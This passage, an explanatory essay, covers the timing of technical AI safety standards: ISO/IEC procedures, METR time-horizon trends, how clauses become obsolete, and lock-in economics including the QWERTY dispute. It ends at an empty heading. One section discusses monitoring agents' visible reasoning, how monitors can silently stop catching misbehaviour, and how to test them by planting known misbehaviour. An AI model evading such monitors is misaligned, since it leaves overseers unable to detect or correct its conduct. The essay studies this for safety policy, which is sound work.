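# When to fix technical AI safety standards while AI capabilities change quickly

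## What a technical AI safety standard is and how one gets fixed

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets rules, methods or characteristics for repeated use. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers, how laptops join Wi-Fi networks and the process carmakers use to manage safety-critical electronics. A technical AI safety standard addresses the risks of artificial intelligence. It may define what a foundation model is, set out how to test one for a dangerous ability, or list the steps a developer must take before release. An international committee has been writing AI standards since 2018, and AI systems have changed much faster than the standards in that time.

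Fixing a standard means settling its text so that firms, testers and regulators can rely on it until the responsible committee formally revises it. If the committee fixes the standard late, systems go into use in the meantime with no agreed protection, but a text fixed early may describe outdated technology.

### Standards, laws and company policies

A standard is usually defined as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". This definition comes from Guide 2, a glossary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued in 2004. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, repeats it in its entry *standard* (2013). The consensus requirement excludes a text that one company wrote for itself, and the approval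 requirement excludes a research paper. A note to the entry adds that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. Such results exist for fuses and bridge bolts, but the lack of them is often the main obstacle to setting standards for the most capable AI models.

Consensus does not require every objection to be resolved. The Directives that govern ISO and IEC committees (ISO/IEC, 2026) define it as general agreement without sustained opposition on matters of substance from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to such opposition. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail.

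Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. Lawmakers often borrow the text of standards. Under the definitions in HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's standards body, a technical regulation may state its requirements directly or refer to a standard that contains them. In the European Union, a product that meets a harmonised standard can be presumed to meet the law once the European Commission has reviewed and cited that standard, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

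A technical specification is more detailed and easier to change. It prescribes exactly what a product, process or service must do and, ideally, how to check that it does. ISO and IEC also use "Technical Specification" as the name for a type of document that a committee may publish while its subject is still developing. The procedure for publishing one is shorter than for a full International Standard.

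A company safety framework is a policy published by an AI developer that ties safeguards to the abilities its models reach. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. Frameworks are quick to update because a developer can rewrite its own without a vote or anyone's consent. But competitors don't have to follow them, and outsiders can't stop a developer from changing them.

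### Why firms want some standards and resist others

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) sorts standards by the incentives behind them. An interconnection standard, which Cihon calls a "network" standard, lets products or organisations work together. A phone that can call every other phone is more useful than one that can call only its own model, so makers want a common protocol. The parties may need a committee to agree on the standard, but it needs no outside enforcement afterwards because nobody gains by leaving.

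A harm-limiting standard (Cihon's "enforced" standard) protects people other than the firm that pays for it. Suppose a safety test costs a developer *c* and prevents harm worth *h*, and the developer would bear only a share *s* of that harm. Society gains from the test whenever *h* > *c*, but the developer runs it unprompted only if *sh* > *c*. Competition makes this worse, since a rival who skips the test saves *c* and ships sooner. Outside pressure must add a penalty or reward *p* large enough that *sh* + *p* > *c*.

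Cihon found several sources of pressure to follow standards. Regulations cite them, governments write them into purchasing rules, and multinational companies require their contractors to meet them. Following a standard can also protect a firm in a lawsuit and lower its insurance premiums. Regulated firms sometimes lobby to extend the rules to their competitors. After the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that foreign firms would face the same limits.

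By 2017 ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, though certification could cost a facility more than $100,000. Firms will evidently pay for a harm-limiting standard if regulators and customers reward them. But Cihon notes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems, and expects no more of AI standards. World Trade Organization rules push countries towards international standards for products and closely related processes, but not for basic research, and Cihon thought a safety standard for AI research itself was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community.

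The categories overlap. Cihon classifies ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, as a network standard because firms adopt such process standards to compete, but it also limits harm. Firms will need less pressure to adopt a safety standard that saves them money than one that only costs them money.

### What AI safety standards fix, and who writes them

Existing documents cover six kinds of content, very unevenly.

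- Terms. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), numbered ISO/IEC 22989, supplies definitions for other standards to reuse.
- Risk management steps. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft European standard that went to national members for comment and vote in May 2026.
- Evaluation methods. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI* (2025), a Technical Specification, applies an older series on software testing to AI systems. Testers start from a system's risks and choose their techniques accordingly.
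- Thresholds. The best-established example comes from outside AI. IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electronic systems, grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail. For one in continuous use, the strictest grade allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Frontier AI has no comparable failure rate. Its thresholds sit mainly in company safety frameworks and in law, such as the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.
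- Security controls. ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion 27002 set requirements and a code of practice for protecting information of any kind. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in 2025.
- Incident reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, issued a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It is raw material for a consensus standard more than an example of one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has urged professional organisations to collect anonymised reports on AI risks from industry.

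The central international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It first met in April 2018 and had over 80 liaisons with other committees and organisations by November 2024, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Countries vote in it through their national standards bodies. Its European counterpart, JTC 21, is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC and writes the standards that support the EU AI Act. JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. These include EN 18286, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. EVS, Estonia's standards body, describes it as the first of its kind in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026).

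The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, issued its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards, began a series on ethics and autonomous systems in 2016, including a project on systems that fail safely. Cihon judged SC 42 a more influential international venue than IEEE, because governments write ISO standards into regulation and Cihon could find no such mandates for IEEE standards.

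### From proposal to withdrawal

SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, is a good example to trace because its subject changed while the committee was writing it. The 2026 Directives set out these stages for a new International Standard. "Participating members" are the national bodies that take an active part in a committee.

| Stage | Text | What it takes to move on | Default period for votes or comments |
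|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of participating members voting; experts from at least four or five of them | 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group | None set |
| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus, as the chair judges it | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | Two-thirds of participating members voting; no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
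| Approval | Final draft | The same majorities | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | Correction of remaining errors | None; publication follows within 6 weeks |

The votes and the comment period alone take 38 weeks, not counting the time needed to draft the text and answer objections. A committee can shorten the process by skipping the committee stage, or by going straight from a successful enquiry vote to publication if the text needs no technical change. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless it gets a single extension of up to a year. Details differ between standards bodies, but the AI Standards Hub describes the same broad six-stage process across ISO, IEEE, the British body BSI and the UN telecommunications agency ITU.

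ISO/IEC 22989, a standard vocabulary for AI, was already a working draft when Cihon surveyed the field in January 2019. ISO and IEC published it on 19 July 2022. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the standard had no entries for generative AI, foundation models or large language models. SC 42 registered an amendment on 27 October 2023 and began the committee-draft ballot on 21 October 2024, according to ISO/IEC's project record for *Amendment 1*. ISO/IEC's draft *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025) defines the missing terms, along with "prompt", "token" and "transformer", and adds a passage on AI alignment, the effort to keep AI systems in line with human values and expectations. The draft went to an enquiry vote from 25 August to 17 November 2025. The last stage in ISO/IEC's later entry for the amendment is the close of that vote, dated 18 November 2025. The European version is planned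 for publication in March 2027, four years and eight months after the original standard.

A late definition of "prompt" does little harm because engineers were already using the word without an official one, but a safety test that lagged as far behind the models would do more harm.

Each published document also has a stability date, until which users can expect it to stay unchanged. For the first edition of an International Standard, the committee must set a date within five years of publication. Before that date, the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document, and it may do so early. Each confirmation can extend the date by up to 12 years, and there is no limit on the number of confirmations, so a standard has no maximum age.

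Withdrawing a standard takes a committee decision, with a ballot of at least six weeks if members vote by correspondence. In December 1995, ISO and IEC published *Vocabulary, Part 28*, an earlier glossary of AI and expert systems (programs that reason from hand-written rules). They withdrew it in May 2015, when a new edition of the wider vocabulary replaced it. By then machine learning had displaced expert systems at the centre of the field.

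### The early case for AI safety standards

When Cihon wrote in 2019, ISO/IEC's SC 42 committee had only a few preliminary projects. ISO/IEC's work aimed mostly at efficient markets and IEEE's at ethics, and the leading AI laboratories that shared concerns about risk took part in neither. Cihon argued that standards could spread safe practices and build trust between rival states and developers. A laboratory that publicly committed to a standard would reveal something about its conduct without disclosing all its research. Cihon therefore advised laboratories to learn how standardisation works and researchers to join the committees. Cihon also suggested that some standards could begin outside the formal bodies and move into them later.

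O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call while the EU AI Act was still a proposal. They proposed identifying the technical measures that make catastrophic failures less likely, then ensuring, for instance by law, that frontier developers adopt them. They observed that in the United States, industry experts usually agree on good practice first, private bodies turn some of it into standards, and lawmakers then refer to those standards. A safety measure that nobody has written into a standard in time may therefore be left out of the law. They thought a suitable new body would take several years to build, and wanted work to begin before researchers had finished the safety methods it would standardise.

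They also listed the drawbacks: strong industry influence, slow procedures, a preference for uniformity over experimentation, weak democratic control, and documents that often cost hundreds of dollars to read. Still, they expected committees to update standards faster than legislatures update regulation.

An anonymous commenter on their post, looking back on "my initial report", raised the harder problem that standards usually spread good practice from the leading firms to the rest and seldom change what the leaders do. If the gravest risks come from the most advanced models, a safety standard has to bind the leaders too, perhaps before they have a settled practice for standards committees to copy. The commenter thought this was difficult but not impossible.

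European law has come to rely on standards, as forecast, but developing them has taken longer than hoped. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced exceptional measures to get key AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026.

### Obsolescence, lock-in and the Collingridge dilemma

A standard can fail over time in two ways. The first is obsolescence, when its requirements no longer fit the technology or no longer reduce the risk. The second is lock-in, when it stays in use after a better one is available because switching is expensive or requires many parties to move together. Lock-in comes from the installed base, which is the products, test equipment, certificates and skills that people have built around the standard. A standard can be both obsolete and locked in, in which case firms keep paying for a test that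 no longer protects anyone.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily steer a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know which effects will matter. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. The commissioners could see the dust and act on it, but nobody could yet have made a convincing case for controls on what mass motoring would later do to cities.

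This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, and it rules out simple advice to act early or to wait. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve it, and recommended decisions whose errors people can detect soon and correct cheaply. A standards committee can follow that advice in part, because it chooses the class of document, the level of detail and the stability date. It has much less control over how many firms will have built on the text before someone finds an error.

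## Estimating how long a standard will stay valid

A committee that sets a stability date is predicting that the text will still fit the technology on that date. It can test this prediction for each clause. Let *V* be how long a clause will stay valid, counted from the day the experts settle its technical content, and let *D* be the drafting time from that day to publication. At publication, the clause has *V* − *D* of validity left. If *V* is shorter than *D*, the clause is obsolete before it is published. A clause will last through a five-year stability period only if *V* is at least *D* plus five years.

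A committee can get *D* from its own timetable, but it can estimate *V* only imperfectly, from the record of older standards and the measured pace of AI progress.

### How long earlier IT standards lasted

*Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* (Blind, 2010) estimated the lifetimes of standards, from publication date to withdrawal date, using PERINORM, a database that the British, German and French standards bodies publish.

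A plain average of those lives comes out too low, because it leaves out every standard still in force. Suppose a committee published ten standards on the same day and withdrew four of them, at ages two, three, four and five. The four lasted 3.5 years on average. But six of the ten are still in force after five years, so the typical life must be longer than that. Blind dealt with the problem through survival analysis, a technique from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. The usual estimate of the share of standards that reach age *t* is a product with one term for each age at which a withdrawal occurred:

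*S*(*t*) = (1 − *w*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *w*₂/*n*₂) × …

Here *w* is the number of standards withdrawn at that age and *n* is the number in force just before. In the example, the formula gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.6. It is especially useful when publication dates differ, because each standard then counts only for the ages it has had time to reach.

Blind also used Cox regression, which estimates how much a characteristic of a standard raises or lowers its withdrawal rate. The model is *h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βx*), where *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline rate at age *t*. A standard with the characteristic (*x* = 1) has e^*β* times the withdrawal rate of one without it (*x* = 0). Researchers treat patent citations as a sign of value, so by analogy Blind tested characteristics such as references to other standards.

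Faster change in the underlying technology shortened standards' lifetimes, as did the existence of a successor document. Lifetimes also varied by country. Blind advised standards bodies to adapt their maintenance to each technology and its markets, which is an argument against giving every document the same default review date.

The direction of these findings applies to AI better than any specific number of years would. Blind first presented the study in September 2005, so its data describe the telephone and computing standards of two decades ago. A withdrawal date also shows only when a committee acted, which may be long after the text stopped being useful, as with the 1995 glossary of expert systems. Blind knew of only one earlier quantitative study, by Tineke Egyedi and Petra Heijnen, on how ISO revises its standards. Their chapter, "How stable are IT standards?", appears next to Blind's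 in Egyedi and Blind's *The Dynamics of Standards* (2008). Both studies track what committees do to documents, so a committee that wants to know whether a document still fits its technology has to look at the technology.

### How far AI moves during drafting

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert needs for each one. It then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

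*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "50% time horizon" is *h*, the task length at which the curve crosses one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time for which a model can work alone. It measures the difficulty of the task, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

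If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*d*) over a drafting time of *D* months. The value of *d* depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, gives a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. METR updated the measure on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, gives the newest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

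| Drafting time | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | 102 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 512 times | 1,024 times |

When the doubling time *d* falls from 7 months to 4, a committee that used to take 36 months has to finish in under 21 to face the same growth. Even for a fast committee whose experts settle a test in the committee draft, the default comment and voting periods and the six weeks for publication add up to 32 weeks, with no time allowed for answering comments. That is about two doublings, or a fourfold increase.

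The formula assumes that *d* stays constant, but it may change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that one developer's scores on its own benchmark index have been rising nearly twice as fast as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. If *d* changes partway through, the total number of doublings is the sum of the doublings in each period. Twelve months at 7 months per doubling, followed by twelve at 3.6, give about 5 doublings, or a 33-fold increase. A committee that had planned on 7 months throughout would have expected an 11-fold increase.

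Extrapolating the trend is uninformative over long periods. Three years of drafting and five of stability, at 4 months per doubling, allow 24 doublings, or an increase of about 17 million times. That figure is not a sound forecast, but the trend gives a committee no reason to believe that a clause tied to model ability will still work at the end of a five-year stability period.

### What the doubling time does not measure

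Growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete makes a clause outdated only if the clause depends on what models can do, so a standard does not go out of date in proportion to that growth. While SC 42 worked on its generative AI amendment, the longest task horizons grew roughly sixtyfold by METR's later estimates, from under four minutes for GPT-4 to about three and a half hours for GPT-5, but the meaning of the word "prompt" did not change.

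METR's data give a more reliable estimate of how fast time horizons are growing than of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A committee can therefore use *d* to plan its timetable with some confidence, but it should be wary of requirements that depend on a specific horizon, such as "models that can complete eight-hour tasks".

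The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do a task. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

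METR's original tasks also had answers that a computer could check. The November update added open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Slower growth means a longer *d*, which changes 2^(*D*/*d*), whereas the gap in level alone would not.

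The right *d* depends on the clause. For a test of hacking ability, METR's figure is a reasonable starting value, because hacking tasks resemble the ones METR uses. A requirement about how well a model handles messy office work will probably stay valid longer. If a committee cannot tell which value fits, it should run the calculation with both 4 and 7 months and see whether its decision changes.

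### Three ways a standard ages

A test saturates when the strongest models succeed at nearly all of it, so that it can no longer show which of them is more capable. This happened to METR's task suite in 2026. In January, METR enlarged the suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By early March, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had guessed in mid-January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months she thought that guess was far too low. On 8 May, 99 days after the enlarged suite was introduced, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

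Saturation is the one kind of ageing that the doubling time can help to predict. If a test works until ability has grown by a factor *G*, then

*V* = *d* × log₂ *G*

In January METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A ceiling of 16 hours is three times that, or about 1.6 doublings, which would take 207 days if the doubling time *d* is 131 days and 140 days if it is 89. METR had posted its first result for the model on 19 December 2025, 140 days before the notice. The exact match with the shorter estimate is luck, since the interval around the model's score ran from under 3 hours to over 12, but the method gave the right order of magnitude. A standard that had fixed this suite in December 2025 and taken 18 months to publish would have come out about a year after the suite stopped working. METR could add longer tasks by November because nobody else had to vote on the change.

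The safety implications of saturation depend on the kind of test. If every new model shows a dangerous ability when tested for it, developers can no longer use that test to clear a model for release and need other evidence that it is safe. If every new model passes a test of its safeguards, either the safeguards have improved or the attacks in the test are out of date, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

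A threshold can stop tracking risk even if the number in it can still be measured. Many safety requirements apply from the day a developer releases a model. On 12 October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that rapid progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. A rule that starts at release doesn't cover what a model does inside the company before then. Thresholds based on training compute can also stop tracking risk if developers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

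Other thresholds are hard to judge when they matter. Anthropic's safety framework has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Models meet it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's investigation of the company as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Both readings are possible because the limit is 2, the estimate on one index is 1.9, and the cause is disputed. A standards committee would have to write such a threshold so that two testers with the same data reach the same answer, which is difficult when the threshold depends on why something happened.

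The last kind of ageing affects safety methods, which rely on some property of the models and stop working if new models lack it. For example, developers can catch misbehaviour by monitoring an AI agent's actions and visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported, from AISI's tests of models before release, that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

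Doubling times can't predict this sort of failure, because a developer can change how it trains or builds models at any time. The failure is also harder to notice than a saturated test, which produces suspiciously uniform scores. A monitor that has stopped catching bad behaviour produces clean reports, much like one watching a well-behaved model, so a firm could go on meeting the clause for years. A standard that relies on such a method therefore needs a test of the method itself, such as planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitor finds it.

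### Why definitions, records and reports last longer

A duty to report incidents requires a description of what happened, when, to whom and with which version of the system. This information is as relevant for a model that can work through a week-long task as for one that fails after five minutes, so the duty stays valid as capabilities change. Record-keeping duties last for the same reason. They also produce the evidence that a threshold no longer fits or a method has failed, so they become more useful as other clauses become outdated.

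A standard's definitions become outdated mostly because newer terms are missing. The gaps in ISO/IEC 22989 did not make its existing entries wrong, and an amendment can fill them. But a definition that includes a number or names a technique can itself become outdated. If "frontier model" is defined by training compute, the definition will become outdated in the same way as any other threshold. Record-keeping requirements can also become outdated. For example, a requirement to keep a model's visible reasoning becomes less useful if that reasoning stops reflecting how the model reached its answer.

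Insurers face a similar timing problem. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that loss models built from past claims will always lag behind AI agents, because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. They recommend policies with durable definitions, a shared database of incidents, and regular performance evaluations to keep prices current. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work on AI security. Sharing information and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The participants were not judging durability, so this is only indirect support, but it suggests that clauses that stay valid for longer, such as those on sharing incidents, are also worth having.

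A committee can grade each clause by how much it depends on the abilities or inner workings of current models. The lifetimes below are rough judgements, counted from the day the experts settle the text. They are based on the assumption that ability keeps doubling about every four months.

| Kind of clause | Likely life | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named test with a fixed set of tasks | Under a year | The hardest tasks set a ceiling. Three doublings, or about 12 months, use up an eightfold margin. |
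| Numerical threshold for ability or computing power | One to two years | The number stays measurable, but its link to harm weakens as developers change how they build and use models. |
| Named safety method, such as monitoring visible reasoning | Unpredictable; one new generation of models could end it | It relies on a property that developers do not guarantee and may remove by accident. |
| Testing procedure that leaves the choice of tasks to the tester | Two to five years | Testers can replace saturated tasks without changing the text, though new kinds of system may need a new procedure. |
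| General security controls and risk management steps | Three to five years | They govern the organisation more than the model, but attackers who use AI raise the level of protection needed. |
| Definitions without numbers or named techniques | Five years or more, with additions | Existing terms keep their meaning, while new technology creates gaps. |
| Record-keeping and incident-reporting duties | Five years or more | They cover events and decisions, whatever the model can do. Only fields tied to one technique need early revision. |

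## Finding what would make a standard hard to change

A clause that stays valid for only a year does little damage if the committee can replace it in a month. METR was free to extend its saturated task suite, but a regulator that had written the old tasks into a licence condition, or a testing firm that had trained its auditors on them, would have had reasons to keep them. So a committee that has estimated how long a clause will stay valid also needs to work out what would make it hard to replace after that.

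Since the 1980s, economists have studied what makes a standard hard to change, mostly for products with network benefits, such as telephones and keyboards. Safety standards differ from these products in important ways, but the economists' models are a good place to start.

### Two firms and a better test

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one if firms have incomplete information, but not if they have complete information and identical preferences.

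Suppose two firms test AI models for customers who want comparable results. Both use an old test, and a better one appears. The table gives one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | The other firm keeps the old test | The other firm switches |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps the old test | 5 | 3 |
| This firm switches | 2 | 8 |

Suppose firm A decides first while firm B watches. If A switches, B can follow and earn 8 or stay behind and earn 3, so it follows. A can predict this, so it is choosing between 8 and 5, and it switches. If the two had to choose at the same moment, each might stay put for fear of ending up alone with 2. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) point out in *Coordination and Lock-In* that deciding in sequence removes this problem, so long as one trusts long chains of reasoning about what later firms will do. The chain is short with two firms, but with forty it is much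 less reliable.

Now suppose A doesn't know what B wants. With probability *q*, B is keen and has the profits in the table. Otherwise B is reluctant, perhaps because it has just bought equipment for the old test, and would earn only 2 if both switched. A reluctant B would stay behind and earn 3, leaving A alone with 2. If A goes first, it can expect

8*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 6*q*

which beats the 5 it already earns only if *q* is above one half. At *q* = 0.4, A expects 4.4 and keeps the old test. If B is in fact keen but has the same doubts about A, it keeps the old test too, and each firm forgoes $3 million a year. Economists call this "excess inertia".

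Each firm also has a reason to wait for the other to take the risk of starting. Suppose a keen B would start with probability *r*, and the opportunity is lost if neither firm starts. If A waits, its expected payoff is 5 + 3*qr*, because it can follow safely once B has started. A therefore starts only if *q* is above 1/(2 − *r*). At *q* = 0.6, two keen firms that reason this way each start with probability 1/3, so the probability that neither starts is 4/9.

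If both firms are keen, they can solve the problem just by telling each other before either commits. A standards committee gives them a place to do so, and its ballots show how many members want the change. If B really is reluctant, the firms have a conflict of interest that better information won't remove.

### When users arrive one at a time

The second model, from *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), covers a gradual switch to a new standard when the old one already has an installed base. The first users to switch bear most of the difficulty of being temporarily incompatible with everyone else, while later users get the benefit with less of that difficulty. Too few people may therefore be willing to switch early, which is again excess inertia.

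The opposite mistake is to switch when the total losses exceed the gains. Users who stay with the old standard lose support as newcomers stop joining them, and the newcomers have no reason to count that loss. Suppose 20 small firms hold certificates to an old standard and 5 new firms are choosing between it and its successor. The successor is worth $2 million more to each new firm, a total gain of $10 million. If each of the 20 loses $1 million because auditors and customers drop the old certificate, the total loss is $20 million. The new firms choose the successor anyway, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum". For a safety standard, the sum must also include harm to the public, so the switch would still be worth making if the new standard prevented over $10 million more harm than the old one.

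Announcements can also delay adoption, because people who expect something better may wait for it. Farrell and Klemperer cite Dranove and Gandal's finding that advance news of DIVX, a competing format, delayed the adoption of DVD. If a committee announces a revision two years ahead, firms may do nothing until it arrives.

### The QWERTY dispute

Neither model explains how the old standard came to dominate. The economists Paul David and Brian Arthur argued that small early events can determine which standard dominates, even if they seem unimportant at the time. An outcome is "path dependent" if it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions.

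Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes Arthur's model, which has two techniques, A and B, and two kinds of adopter. The first kind gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and the second kind gets the reverse. Each technique gains 1 in value for every ten people who have already adopted it. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even the second kind gets more from A, so everyone who adopts later chooses A. If the two kinds of adopter arrive in random order, which technique gets that lead depends on chance.

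Arthur also showed how everyone could end up worse off. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B is worth 4, but every ten adoptions add 1 to A's value and 3 to B's. The first adopter picks A, and so does everyone after, because B never gets its first users. B would have matched A after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A.

The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the United States had at most slightly more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers used QWERTY machines from the start. By the mid-1890s manufacturers were converging on QWERTY, just as better mechanisms were removing the key jamming that had shaped the layout. David identified three causes: typists' skills had to match their machines,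 the whole system became cheaper to use as more people used it, and typists could not easily unlearn what they knew. Manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

David also thought QWERTY was the wrong standard. His evidence was a wartime US Navy experiment in which switching to a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak, supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

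Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which they retold for general readers in Reason as *Typing Errors* (1996). In the Navy experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's layout gained 75% in speed, while 18 who had more training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the experimenters measured the two groups differently, which shrank the QWERTY gain, and by one account Dvorak ran the experiment himself. In a better-controlled government study in the 1950s, ten typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. With further training, they improved more slowly than a matched group on QWERTY.

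In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis also proposed a stricter test for claims of this kind. They argued that a choice that looks bad in hindsight proves little, because people may have chosen as well as they could with what they knew. Under their test, a market has failed only if somebody could have recognised a better option and reached it at a cost below the gain. They doubted that anyone had demonstrated such a case.

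David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the critics' argument was circular. They inferred that QWERTY must be good enough because firms had not replaced it, which assumes that markets correct such mistakes. He also asked why only one side had to prove its case with numbers. Puffert accepts that retraining typists would cost more than it is worth, but defends the claim that history left people with a somewhat worse keyboard. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

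New typists still choose QWERTY, even though they have nothing to unlearn. Farrell and Klemperer use this choice to estimate the value of compatibility. If QWERTY is 5% slower than an alternative layout and typing takes up a fifth of the working day, a new typist who learns QWERTY gives up 1% of earnings. Being able to use everyone else's keyboard must be worth at least that much to the typist.

QWERTY was also less of an accident than David supposed. On an 1896 Remington typewriter, the keys most likely to jam were those whose metal arms sat side by side. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often such pairs of letters occur together in *A Tale of Two Cities*. They occur about once every 860 words with QWERTY, and would occur once every 27 with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY therefore solved the jamming problem very well, and it stayed in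 use after that problem had disappeared.

The keyboard is therefore weak evidence that lock-in causes large losses, but quite good evidence that a requirement can survive long after the reason for it has gone. A standards committee would also fare worse than the typewriter makers under Liebowitz and Margolis's test. Remington's mechanics settled the layout in 1873, more than a decade before touch typing and some sixty years before Dvorak's patent, so they could not have taken either into account. A committee that fixes a named set of test tasks in 2026 already has reason to expect the set to saturate within a year or so, so leaving no way to replace the tasks would be an avoidable mistake.

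### IPv6 and TLS 1.3

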